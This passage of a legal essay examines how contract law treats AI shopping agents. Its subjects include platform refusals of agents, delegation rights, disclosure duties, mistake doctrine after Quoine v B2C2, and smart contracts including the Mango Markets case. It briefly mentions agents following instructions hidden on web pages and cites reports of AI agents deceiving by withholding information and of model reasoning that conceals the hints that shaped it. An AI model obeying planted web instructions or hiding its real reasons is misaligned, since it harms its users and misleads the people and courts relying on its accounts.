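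Terms of service bind those who accept them, so they are less useful against the company that provides the agent. Perplexity doesn't become a party to a shopper's agreement with Amazon by writing software for him. A platform could argue that the provider accepted the terms itself, perhaps when it opened accounts to test its product. It could also argue that the provider wrongly induced customers to break their contracts, which is known as tortious interference. WSGR lists tortious interference and trespass to a computer system among the claims still available.

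Shifting attention to terms of service may expose shoppers to liability. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling. But in comments published with the article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks what it means for Perplexity's users if Perplexity itself is not responsible. He recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software ticket brokers used to buy up scarce tickets. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning raises the question of whether Ticketmaster should have sued the brokers instead. Goldman worries that people could incur liability without realising it if they have to check every website's terms before visiting, but he acknowledges that Amazon made its wishes very clear.

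### Security, control and the choice of a tool

Amazon compares shopping agents with food delivery apps and online travel agencies. It argues that such companies should operate openly and accept a restaurant's or airline's decision not to take part. The comparison is useful on openness but less so on refusal, because a delivery app approaches a restaurant as a business in its own right, while an agent like Comet acts for someone who already has an account and is allowed to buy the same goods themselves.

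Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. This overstates the law. A gym that admits a member can still turn away his personal trainer, and a contract can control how a customer uses a service as well as whether he may use it. Perplexity's position is more attractive as an argument about what the law should be. A blind customer may depend on software to read and operate a shop's website, and it would be hard to justify letting the shop decide which software he uses.

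Security is the better reason for giving platforms a say. An agent that follows an instruction hidden on a web page could empty a customer's account, and the shop may have to deal with the refunds and complaints. The Ninth Circuit found that Amazon had not produced enough evidence of such risks, but it did not dismiss them in general.

Platforms also have commercial reasons to refuse agents. Amazon has launched its own agents, and it complained that Muse bypasses the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Jones Day reports that Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a competitor that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. A block can protect both customers' passwords and the company's advertising income, and outsiders often cannot tell which was the main reason for it.

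Civil liberties groups also worry about the effect on journalism and research. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief jointly with the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that journalists and researchers study online platforms with automated tools that depend on users volunteering access to their accounts. If the CFAA were read to require the platform's permission, a company could forbid research into its own conduct. This is a strong argument against using a criminal statute, but a weaker one against a shop that simply blocks purchases.

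### The argument for delegation rights

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether a person must operate an account by hand. They propose a delegation right, which no court has recognised. It is an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use privileges she already has. The proxy acts in her name and can do only what she could do herself, and she can withdraw the authority at any time. The right would not cover scraping, evading security checks or ignoring limits on the number of requests.

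In their economic model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each make investments that are worth most if the three deal with one another. For example, the provider adapts its agent to one shop's website. The three cannot settle every detail by contract in advance, so they bargain over the gains after they have invested. The model divides those gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the three could join.

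Some invented figures show how this works. Say that a user who shops by hand creates $30 of value with the platform, and that an agent with the platform's full cooperation raises the total to $90. If the platform may refuse agents, the user and the provider can create nothing without it. If the user has a right to delegate, they can create $60 even when the platform does not cooperate. No one creates anything alone, and the provider and the platform create nothing without a user. The shares of the $90 are then:

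| Who decides | User | Provider | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | $35 | $20 | $35 |
| The user | $45 | $30 | $15 |

The parties can join in six possible orders. When the platform decides, the provider adds $60 in the two orders in which it joins last and nothing in the other four, for an average of $20. Under a right to delegate, the provider also adds $60 when it joins straight after the user, which raises its average to $30.

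Suppose that adapting the agent costs the provider $22. The agent would add $60 of value, but a provider that expects to receive only $20 of it will not build the agent. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and it is the main drawback that Zhang and Xu find in leaving the choice to platforms. With a right to delegate, the provider expects $30 and builds the agent.

That right creates its own problem, because the provider does not bear all the harm its agent causes. It has no reason to pay for a $5 safety measure that would prevent $15 of fraud against other people. Zhang and Xu therefore favour "certified delegation". If an agent met verifiable standards for matters such as user authorisation, record-keeping, data use and security, a platform could not refuse it merely for being automated, but the platform could refuse any other agent. In the example, the provider would spend $27 in total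 to secure its $30. The net gain to everyone would be $33, compared with $23 under an unconditional right to delegate and nothing if the platform decides.

Zhang and Xu present their simulations as illustrations and accept that different figures could reverse the ranking. They find platform control more attractive where other people's privacy or the system's security matters most, as it might on a social network. Their model gives a clear reason to worry about a platform's veto, but it can't show how large the loss is on Amazon. Much would also depend on the certifier, since an agent may switch to a different model within months of passing a test.

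European payments law has had a similar arrangement for years. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a customer with an online bank account has the right to use an authorised outside service to make payments from it. The service must identify itself to the bank, and the bank can deny it access only for objectively justified reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access. Legislators could create a similar right to use shopping agents, though customers need it less when they can easily go to another shop.

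### Duties to disclose that an agent is acting

Amazon would have had less to complain about if Comet had identified itself, but Amazon could then have blocked it at once. Requiring agents to identify themselves, without limiting platforms' power to refuse them, effectively lets platforms choose which agents to admit. If platforms could refuse agents only for good reasons, providers would have much less excuse for concealing them.

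The best-known duty to disclose is in article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which applies from August 2026. The provider of an AI system meant to interact directly with people must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If the wholesaler's agent emails a salesman in Lyon to negotiate a price, the salesman should be told. But the duty protects only natural persons, so it does not apply when an agent sends its order to a website or to another company's agent. Article 50 would therefore not have required Comet to identify itself to Amazon's servers.

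A narrower California law prohibits using a bot to communicate with people online with intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and encourage a sale. An agent that only fills in an order form is unlikely to break this law.

Article 9 of the Model Law on Automated Contracting preserves any duty under other law to disclose information about an automated system, along with the consequences of failing to do so, but adds no disclosure duty itself. A country that enacts the Model Law will still have to decide whether a buyer must tell a seller that software is placing the order.

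The European Law Institute has written non-binding principles and model rules for consumers who buy through digital assistants. The rules attribute an assistant's acts to the consumer, who keeps the ordinary protections of consumer law. They also favour disclosing that an assistant is being used and discourage traders from putting up barriers to it. The Amazon dispute lacks roughly this exchange of disclosure for access. The company supplying the assistant has duties too, including disclosing conflicts of interest, which would have helped the shopper whose agent passed over a $425 offer for one at $450.

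A sale usually stands even if an agent doesn't disclose that it is a program. Contract law seldom requires buyers to volunteer facts about themselves, and a shop that sells kettles to anyone loses nothing by selling one to a program. But if an agent ticks a box marked "I am not a robot" to buy limited-edition trainers that the shop reserves for human customers, the shop may be able to cancel the sale for misrepresentation. The shop would have to show that the statement was false in a way that mattered and that it relied on the statement when it accepted the order. The agent's answer counts as the user's, so the user could not defend the sale by proving that he never saw the box.

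## Mistaken and unexpected acts

A buyer who knows that a seller's offer contains a mistake usually cannot hold the seller to it. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, a 1939 English case, a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound when he meant per piece. The two sides had negotiated in pieces, as the trade normally did, so the buyer could not reasonably have believed the offer, and the seller was not bound. This rule is called unilateral mistake, meaning a mistake by one side only. It could help the wholesaler even though the order for 5,000 units counts as his own act. But the rule depends mainly on what the other side knew, and the seller's staff were asleep when its agent accepted the order.

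### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

The leading case on mistakes between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. B2C2, an English company, traded there using software written almost entirely by its director Maxime Boonen. The trouble developed over six days in April 2017:

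1. Quoine changed some passwords on 13 April but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new orders, and no alert went out because the alert was switched off.
2. By 19 April the exchange had few orders left. Its system wrongly calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. It automatically placed orders to buy Ethereum with their Bitcoin at the best price available.
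3. B2C2's software had too few market prices to work from, so it used a fallback that Boonen had written months earlier, which was to sell one Ethereum for 10 Bitcoin. The market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin.
4. The orders matched. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ethereum for about 3,093 Bitcoin. At the market rate it would have received about 12.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and took the Bitcoin back. B2C2 sued for breach of contract because Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible. Quoine answered that the trades were invalid because its two customers had bought by mistake. The court assumed, without deciding, that Quoine could use its customers' mistake as its own defence. It held, by four judges to one, that the trades were valid and that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

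### Why the majority upheld the trades

Singapore law has two versions of unilateral mistake. At common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge. A court can also cancel the contract under equity, a more flexible body of judge-made rules, if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

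No person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The programs were deterministic and could do only what their programmers had written, so the majority asked what the programmer knew. The trial judge had reached the same view by contrasting trading software with a kitchen blender. The relevant intention in using a blender is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and starts it, while for trading software it is the programmer's, because he caused it to work as it did.

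The relevant period runs from the writing of the program until the contract forms, because the programmer or the person running theProgram may discover after writing it that others are making mistakes, and keep it running to profit from them. The majority therefore considered whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that.

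The evidence favoured him. He had included a fallback price to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something extraordinary happened in the market. He had reduced it from a very high figure to 50 Bitcoin and then to 10. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might occur. There was no evidence that he learned of Quoine's fault before the trades. B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" at 6.15 the next morning, but by then the contracts already existed.

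The majority also held that the customers had made the wrong kind of mistake, because they were wrong about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of their contracts. The court relied on *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing them to be old. A seller who notices that belief can still enforce the sale, unless he knows the buyer thinks the seller is *promising* old oats.

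This reasoning gives traders certainty, and they could have bargained for a right to review unusual trades. But the majority described the parties as content with what their algorithms did, at least "within the ambit of their programmed parameters". The wholesaler's agent exceeded its spending limit, so his case may be different.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, agreed that the customers had made no mistake about a term. He would still have cancelled the trades in equity, because the error was as fundamental as a mistake about a term.

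Lord Mance thought the programmer test was almost impossible to satisfy. Boonen would have needed to foresee these particular trades, or to believe that every trade at his fallback price must result from a mistake. When two people trade, a court can consider what each could see of the market at the time, which is often the best evidence that one of them recognised the other's error. The majority's test excludes that evidence because the parties used computers, which Lord Mance described as "outworkers, not overlords".

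Lord Mance proposed a different test. A court could cancel the trades if a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that they could only be the result of a fundamental error. He thought that B2C2's morning email almost settled the matter. The company was connected to 15 exchanges, so Boonen could see that no market upheaval explained the price. Lord Mance considered it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep a windfall that Boonen had recognised as an error as soon as he saw it.

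Quoine's carelessness did not change Lord Mance's mind. He pointed out that the same problem would have arisen if a mouse had eaten through a cable. He preferred an equitable remedy because a court can refuse it when an innocent third party has since bought the property.

The majority considered it artificial to imagine a person taking a last look at a deal when the parties had chosen a system without one. Lord Mance replied that it was more artificial to judge the trades by what Boonen had thought months earlier, and his argument is the stronger one. His assumption that a reversal would harm nobody is weaker, because B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the Bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Neither side treated those sales as an obstacle to reversal, so the court never examined how much difficulty they would have caused.

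### Article 8 of the Model Law

Legislators could settle some of this by enacting article 8 of the Model Law on Automated Contracting. Even when an automated system's act counts as one party's own, the other party cannot rely on it if both of these conditions hold:

- **Surprise:** the party to whom the act belongs could not reasonably have expected it.
- **Knowledge:** the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

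UNCITRAL's guide (2025) explains that article 8 is an exception to the rule that a business bears the risk of its own system's output, and that surprise alone does not trigger it. An obvious error is not enough either if the user should have expected it. If the wholesaler's agent had twice ordered ten times too much last month and he had left it running, he could not use article 8 even against a seller who recognised the error.

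A court decides whether an act was reasonably foreseeable by looking at the circumstances when it occurred, including the type of deal, trade practice and what the user had learned about the system. Knowing that AI agents make mistakes should not make every mistake foreseeable, although a seller may argue that it does. UNCITRAL wrote the article mainly for systems with unpredictable outputs, and it would be almost useless if this general knowledge defeated every claim.

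A party can use the exception to undo a whole sale, to deny that an unexpected term is part of the contract, or to deny that an unexpected message to a connected device was a breach. The exception covers programming faults, transmission errors and interference by outsiders, as well as surprising output from a system that works as designed. It does not cover a person's typing mistake in a website order, because UNCITRAL deals with that in article 14 of the Electronic Communications Convention.

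Article 8 is optional. During the drafting, some worried that a special rule could interfere with existing law on mistake and with established trade practice. It could also treat the same error differently depending on whether a clerk or a program made it, which UNCITRAL's texts usually try to avoid. Others thought that some countries could use the article to fill gaps in their law, so the drafters left the choice to each legislature. A country that enacts it still keeps its ordinary law of mistake. Parties can also agree on their own rules, as trading platforms do when they provide for reversing erroneous trades.

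### *Quoine* under article 8

In *Quoine*, B2C2 would be relying on an unexpected act, the orders to buy Ethereum at any available price. If those orders belonged to the two customers, the customers could probably show surprise. A co-founder of one of them, Pulsar, testified that it had never contemplated such prices, and the trial judge accepted this. However, Quoine's website warned that its system might produce an "aberrant value". The warning was not part of the contract, but B2C2 could cite it as evidence that a trader should have expected an occasional bad price. Surprise would also be harder to show if a court attributed the orders to Quoine, whose system placed them and whose staff had forgotten the update.

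The harder issue is B2C2's knowledge. UNCITRAL's guide refers to what a reasonable person in the same situation would have known. B2C2 wins if that person is asleep while his software trades, because he knows nothing, but loses if he is looking at the price and the market, because he recognises the error. The guide sets the time for judging surprise as the moment the system acts, but it sets no time for judging knowledge. If a court could count what B2C2 knew at 6.15 the next morning, Quoine would have a very strong case.

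Article 8 applies "unless otherwise agreed", and both sides to the trades had accepted the exchange's terms, which made filled orders irreversible. B2C2 could also have argued that accepting these terms was an agreement to exclude the article, and a court might have accepted this. Enacting article 8 would therefore have strengthened Quoine's defence without guaranteeing that it would succeed.

### Section 10 and the American law of mistake

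Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual escape the effect of an error he made in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person" if that agent gave him no chance to prevent or correct it. For example, the rule covers a shopper who wants 100 widgets but types 1,000 into a shop's website and has no opportunity to correct the number. The shop can protect itself with a simple confirmation screen.

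The text published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes sets three further conditions. The shopper must promptly report the error and say that he did not intend to be bound, must take reasonable steps to return what he received, and must not have used it or benefited from it. The parties cannot change these rules by contract.

Lawyers disagree about whether section 10 also helps a person whose own AI agent makes the mistake. Stern and Greenwood believe it does. In one of their examples, a shopping agent buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They say the customer may reverse the purchase if the agent gave her no way to prevent or correct the error. They advise providers to let customers review each purchase, partly because a customer who reviews an order and does nothing has arguably ratified it. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the act similarly. South and colleagues describe a narrower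 rule, for an individual who errs while interacting with an electronic agent.

The narrower reading is better because the section requires an error "made by the individual", and the customer who asked for one mug made none. According to the act's official comment, an error by the electronic agent is a system error, which falls under the general law of mistake unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. The section is also meant to encourage anyone who uses an electronic agent to build in safeguards. But under Stern and Greenwood's reading, the mug seller would lose the sale because the buyer's software lacked a confirmation screen, which the seller cannot add.

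The phrase "another person" most naturally means the seller, because the customer must notify whoever received the order. She might argue that the shopping agent belongs to its provider, who is also "another person". That argument is slightly stronger in Maine, because the Maine Legislature's *Effect of change or error* refers to the electronic agent "of a person", but even there the error must be her own.

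Another part of section 10 may be more useful to businesses, and it covers errors by machines as well as people. Suppose the wholesaler and the seller agree that both their systems will check any order more than five times the usual size. If the wholesaler's system follows the procedure but the seller's system skips a check that would have caught the error, the wholesaler can avoid the order.

Otherwise, the ordinary law of mistake applies. Under section 153 of the Restatement of Contracts, which Stern and Greenwood set out, a party can avoid a contract if he was mistaken about one of its basic assumptions, the mistake affects him materially and he does not bear the risk of it. The other side must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. This rule is more generous than Singapore's because the mistake need not concern a term,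 and the other side's knowledge does not matter if enforcement would be unconscionable. Quoine's customers would therefore have had a better case in an American court.

Deciding who bears the risk of a mistake is likely to cause the most trouble. Stern and Greenwood imagine an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer who has a conference in Paris, Texas. They wonder whether such errors are so well known that people accept the risk simply by using an agent. The Restatement gives the seller some support, since a person who knowingly acts on limited information can bear the risk of being wrong. But a court should hesitate to apply this rule to everyone who uses an agent, because that would remove the mistake defence for automated purchases.

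Stern and Greenwood also suppose that the agent leaves a note telling the French hotel that the customer is coming for a conference in Texas. A receptionist who read the note would have reason to know of the mistake. If only the hotel's booking software processed the note, someone must decide whether the hotel knew.

### Whose knowledge counts when a model acts

The majority in *Quoine* could examine Boonen's reasons because he had chosen the number 10. In the wholesaler's order, no person chose the number 5,000. The engineers who trained the model had never heard of him or his stock, and he wrote only an instruction to buy. The seller's side also has no one whose reasons a court could examine, since nobody there programmed a response to this order.

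The majority's test in *Quoine* is for deterministic programs, so the case leaves the matter open for programs that are not deterministic. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) cites a commentator, Yeo, who suggested adapting the rules of agency for AI that learns its behaviour. The trial judge expected the law to develop for cases where a computer might be said to have "a mind of its own". Blycha and colleagues conclude that the law on contracts formed between AI agents is unsettled. Courts have several possible tests, each with drawbacks.

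The provider that built the model is the nearest equivalent to Boonen, but a provider with thousands of business customers rarely knows anything about a particular sale and is not a party to it. If the provider's knowledge decided the matter, a seller could avoid the law of mistake by renting its agent. Testing what the provider knew would work only in unusual cases, such as when a provider trained an agent to look for other traders' errors.

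**What the user knew.** A user who writes the instruction resembles the person who fills the blender. The majority's reasoning leaves room for a test based on the user's knowledge, since it also considers what the person running the software knew, up to the moment of contract. This test would cover a seller who told an agent to exploit pricing errors, or who noticed the errors and left the agent running. Records can help to prove what the user knew. *Acting with AI* (2026), which is about liability for harm, recommends that courts examine a full log of the user's instructions and approvals and the agent's actions. But the test rewards ignorance, because a seller who never looks at the agent's sales won't know about a mistake.

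The law generally treats a company as knowing what its human agent learns at work. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce can the law of contract adapt* discusses applying agency law to AI in the same way, which would shift the inquiry into intention from the user to the AI agent. This would make it harder to profit from deliberate ignorance. It also deals with an agent that takes advantage of a mistake without being told to. That concern is realistic because, as Kolt notes, AI agents can already deceive people by withholding information.

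It is difficult to prove why an agent acted as it did. Hoffman writes in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* that companies are getting good at preserving what an agent received, what it was allowed to do and what it did, but that a reliable record of *why* it did so may not exist. Hoffman cites research that Anthropic published in 2025, in which planted hints changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, but its written reasoning acknowledged the hints only about a quarter of the time. Asking the model afterwards is no better, because it composes a new explanation each time.

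If the seller's agent wrote "this quantity looks like an error" before accepting, the note is useful evidence for the wholesaler, but the absence of such a note proves little. Hoffman also drafts a contract clause under which neither side could base a claim on an agent's account of its reasoning. The clause has exceptions for fraud, disputed authority and unconscionability, but none expressly for mistake, so a wholesaler who signs it could lose the note as evidence.

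**What a reasonable person would have seen.** Lord Mance's test avoids these problems because a court does not need to know how the software works. Desai and Riedl give the example of a rare book listed at $24 million. Almost anyone would suspect a pricing error, whatever kind of program completed the sale. But the test's result depends on how much the imagined person is told. An order that looks normal on its own may look abnormal to someone who also sees the buyer's warehouse and bank balance. Hindsight is also a danger, since many bad bargains look like errors once they have gone wrong.

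A court could instead consider whether the result is too unfair. Cheong and Zou, in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, note that the law of mistake could not resolve *Quoine* and argue for statutory rules on unconscionable contracts. Such rules could help a consumer who faces a ruinous bill. They would be less useful between companies of similar strength, because a business that makes a bad purchase has not usually been exploited.

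The most workable approach is a version of the reasonable person test in which a court decides whether the error would have been obvious to a competent trader with the information that the seller's system had at the time. This limits hindsight and does not require the court to work out a model's internal reasoning. A seller could still try to appear ignorant by reducing what its system stores, so the court should also assume the trader had the information that similar businesses normally keep.

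Toomey raises a more radical objection in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*. He doubts that words mean anything when the entities agreeing to them have no mental states. If he is right, a contract between two agents may have no terms to be mistaken about. The objection is weak for an order of 5,000 units at $20, because those words have a settled meaning in trade. It would matter more if the agents had negotiated an unusual clause that no person had ever used.

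### The wholesaler's order at midnight

Suppose the wholesaler's agent places the $100,000 order at midnight and the seller's agent accepts within seconds. The seller's manager is the first person to see the order, at eight in the morning, when the goods are still in the warehouse.

The wholesaler has a better case than Quoine in one respect, because his agent broke its own limit and the error concerns the quantity, a term of the contract. But the error is much harder for the seller to notice, because businesses do sometimes place large orders at a normal price, whereas a price 250 times the market rate is almost certainly a mistake. His chances therefore depend heavily on his earlier dealings with the seller, as the table shows.

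| Test | First order from this buyer | Two years of monthly orders for 500 units |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider knew | The sale stands | The sale stands |
| What the seller knew | The sale stands | The sale stands, unless someone noticed before the agent accepted |
| What information the seller's agent had | The sale stands | He has a good case if the agent had his order history |
| What a reasonable person would have seen | The sale stands | He has a good case |
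| Whether the result is too unfair | The sale probably stands | The sale probably stands |

The regular buyer has a good case because a tenfold increase looks like an extra zero, a common error. He could still lose, since he might have been stocking up for a busy season. But the seller's agent could have queried the order and received an answer in seconds, so it is reasonable to expect it to have asked. Under article 8, the buyer would also have to show that he could not have expected his agent to overspend, which would be easier if the agent's provider had described the spending limit as impossible to exceed.

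If the manager reads the order at eight, realises that it must be a mistake and ships the goods anyway, the majority in *Quoine* would disregard what he realised, because the contract formed at midnight. Lord Mance would treat the manager's realisation as strong evidence that the error was obvious. Lord Mance's approach makes more sense here, because at eight the seller has not yet spent anything on the order, and cancelling it would cost far less than shipping 5,000 units that the buyer does not want.

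The result could differ if both agents had relied on the same false information, such as a faulty data feed that reported a national shortage. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* suggests that the separate doctrine of common mistake might then apply. But English courts use it sparingly, and usually require the shared error to make performance impossible or essentially different from what the parties agreed. The seller can still deliver 5,000 ordinary units, so a false belief about demand would probably not be enough.

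Besides capping what his agent can spend, the wholesaler could make it check with him before it buys. Blycha and colleagues describe an agent that buys cinema tickets. Its code requires it to ask its user five times a day how many to buy, and to buy none if nobody answers. A similar check would have held the midnight order until someone at the wholesaler's company woke up.

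## Smart contracts that execute themselves

The seller's manager could question the midnight order because the goods were still in the warehouse when he read it. Payments can move faster than goods, especially through a smart contract, a program that makes a transfer when the conditions in its code are met. Most smart contracts run on a blockchain, a record of balances and transactions that many computers maintain under shared rules. The payments don't go through a bank that could delay or reverse them.

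A smart contract is a program, and not necessarily a contract. UNCITRAL notes that people also deploy these programs with no connection to any agreement, and that calling them "self-executing" can confuse lawyers in some legal systems.

### From deposit to payment

Suppose the wholesaler's agent now keeps to its limit and orders 500 units at $20 each. The two companies agree that he will pay on delivery, and they use a smart contract to hold his $10,000 until then:

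1. A developer publishes the program on the blockchain, where it has its own address and can hold a balance. Anyone with the secret key to an ordinary address can spend what is there. The program's address has no such key, so money leaves it only in the ways the code allows.
2. The agent uses the wholesaler's key to deposit 10,000 stablecoins, tokens that their issuer promises to exchange for a dollar each.
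3. The program records the deposit under two rules. It will pay the seller if the carrier reports delivery by 30 June, and otherwise it will refund the wholesaler after that date.
4. The program cannot see anything outside the blockchain, so it depends on an oracle, a service that copies outside information onto the blockchain. This oracle copies the carrier's tracking data.
5. Once the oracle has reported delivery, the seller's software asks the program to pay. Somebody has to send this request, because the program does not start by itself.
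6. The computers that maintain the blockchain run the code and check the condition. If the record shows a delivery, they move the $10,000 to the seller's address. If it doesn't, the request fails and the money stays where it is.

The AI agent's part ends with the deposit. After that, neither the agent nor the wholesaler can withdraw the money early, even if one of them notices a problem. A signed mandate could prove that the agent had permission to lock up $10,000, but not that the program should have released it.

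### A payment that a court can reverse

Suppose a fault in the carrier's system marks the goods as delivered while all 500 units are still at the seller's premises. The oracle copies the false report, the seller's software requests payment, and the program pays. The code has worked as its developer intended. The seller never ships the goods, and the wholesaler sues.

A court would start with the agreement, which was to pay on delivery. Since the seller delivered nothing, it has no right to keep the money, and the court can order it to repay $10,000. The order requires the seller to make a second payment, back to the buyer, and leaves the blockchain's record of the first payment unchanged.

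| Event | Who holds the $10,000 | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes the deposit | The program | The wholesaler must pay when the goods arrive |
| The false report triggers payment | The seller | The seller has no right to the money unless it delivers |
| The court orders repayment | The seller | The seller must repay |
| The seller obeys | The wholesaler | The seller owes nothing more |

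In its 2021 advice to the British government on smart legal contracts, the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended a remedy for cases where a court cannot change what the blockchain records. The court can order the parties to carry out an "equal and opposite" transaction. The Commission concluded that English law could deal with smart contracts without new legislation.

Code can also be cruder than the agreement it carries out. If the seller had delivered 300 of the 500 units, the wholesaler might keep them and owe $6,000. The program can only pay everything or nothing, so if it paid the full $10,000, a court would have to order the seller to return $4,000.

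A program will also perform a contract that is void. If the agent had bought goods that nobody may legally sell, the program would still have paid for them. The wholesaler might not get his money back, because courts sometimes refuse to help a party to an illegal deal. A binding contract can also be technically reversible. In *Quoine*, the exchange was able to reverse the trades but had no legal right to do so.

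The speed of the payment still matters because it determines who has to go to court. A buyer who pays by invoice can refuse to pay until the goods arrive. The wholesaler has already paid, so he has to find the seller, sue it and enforce the judgment. A court can seize a known company's other assets, and some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at an address. If the seller is anonymous and has already spent the money, the wholesaler may win his case and recover nothing.

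### When code states the terms

The wholesaler has a strong claim because the companies agreed in ordinary language to payment on delivery, and the code only carried out that agreement. His claim would be less certain if the code itself were the agreement.

Under article 6 of the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a court may not hold a contract invalid solely because its terms are in computer code. UNCITRAL included the article because legal writers had questioned whether the law could recognise terms that most people cannot read. UNCITRAL says that code often merely performs terms the parties stated elsewhere, and the article does not apply in those cases. The article also leaves the interpretation of coded terms to other law.

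The same article protects contracts whose terms depend on changing information, such as a price that follows the market. If the companies had agreed that an oracle would set the price on the day of delivery, the changing figure would not by itself invalidate the sale. But the article does not settle who bears the loss when the oracle is wrong, and other law may still require the terms to be certain.

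The Law Commission distinguished three kinds of smart contract. In the first, the contract is in ordinary language and code performs some or all of it. The second is a hybrid, with some obligations in ordinary language and others in code. In the third, the whole contract is in code. For coded terms, the Commission recommended adapting the usual objective test to ask what the terms would mean to a reasonable person who understands code.

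The reasonable programmer's reading is necessary because, if code legally meant whatever the computer did when it ran, a bug could never be a departure from what the parties had agreed. Suppose the wholesaler's program pays when the carrier's status is either "delivered" or "out for delivery". If an ordinary-language contract calls for payment on delivery, the second trigger is a programming error. But if the contract is written only in code, a reasonable programmer would probably read that trigger as a second condition for payment that the parties had chosen.

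Even then, the seller might not be able to keep the money without shipping. The code may specify when the wholesaler pays but not that the seller must deliver, but a court can consider the surrounding facts, which suggest that the $10,000 was for the goods rather than a tracking update. The companies could avoid this argument by following the Commission's advice to state in ordinary language what the code is for and whether the code or the ordinary-language version prevails if they conflict.

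### The claim that code is law

Some blockchain users believe that "code is law", meaning that anyone who uses a program accepts every result the code permits. The idea is attractive because the rules are public and apply to everyone equally, and because traders can rely on a result without worrying that a judge will later undo it.

People who run blockchains have not always treated the code's result as final. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in an investment fund called The DAO to take about 3.6 million units of Ethereum's currency. The code had allowed the withdrawals, but most of the people running Ethereum's computers adopted new software that returned the money to investors. A minority kept the old record as a separate blockchain.

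An American court considered a version of the argument after Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets in October 2022. Mango was a trading platform run by smart contracts, and it let customers borrow against the current value of their holdings. Eisenberg used one of his accounts to sell another a large number of futures tied to the price of MNGO, Mango's own token. He then bought MNGO on other exchanges, from which Mango took its prices, and drove the price up more than tenfold in less than an hour. The second account now showed an enormous profit, which he used as collateral to borrow other customers' money. He withdrew the money, and the collateral lost most of its value when the price fell back.

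Unlike the carrier's false report, Mango's price data was accurate. People really were paying those prices for MNGO, because Eisenberg was.

At Avraham Eisenberg's trial in April 2024, his lawyers argued that he had broken no law because Mango had allowed the trades, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*. The jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian set aside all three verdicts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud and vacated the other two convictions, which left the government free to consider a new trial on them.

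The two commodities convictions failed because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the government relied on two links to the court's district. Staff of a contractor in Manhattan had helped identify the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried and failed to withdraw his tokens. The judge held that neither event was an essential part of the crimes.

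The wire fraud ruling matters more here, because that charge required a false statement. Prosecutors argued that Eisenberg had misrepresented the value of his collateral by pressing a button marked "borrow". The judge replied that Mango had measured the value itself. Mango also had no terms of service. The judge said there was "just the word 'borrow'" and found no evidence that Mango had made customers promise to repay.

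This ruling supports "code is law" less than it first seems to. The judge relied on the absence of a written promise, so a page of ordinary terms might have changed the result without any change to the code. He was also deciding whether Eisenberg had committed a crime, not whether he could keep the money. A civil court can order repayment without finding that anyone lied. In January 2023 a company behind Mango sued Eisenberg for about $47 million, the amount he kept after returning the rest under a deal that Mango's token holders had approved.

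WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) reports that the judge treated Mango's design as relevant to what happened on Mango, but not to Eisenberg's purchases on other exchanges. Traders on those exchanges had not accepted Mango's code, and his buying affected the prices they saw. So "code is law" could at most bind the people who chose to use the program.

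Prosecutors appealed the acquittal. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that their brief, filed on 22 December 2025, argued that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay. They added that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. The guide is their best evidence because it suggests that the terms were not only in the code. Eisenberg could fairly reply that a lender that checks only the collateral may have agreed to rely on it alone if the borrower doesn't repay. According to Venable, the judge also found that venue was wrong for the wire fraud charge, so prosecutors would have to overcome that finding too to restore the verdict.

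### Who answers when nobody controls the code

The wholesaler knows who received his money. Users of other smart contracts may know only the program's address, and its developers may have given up all control over it.

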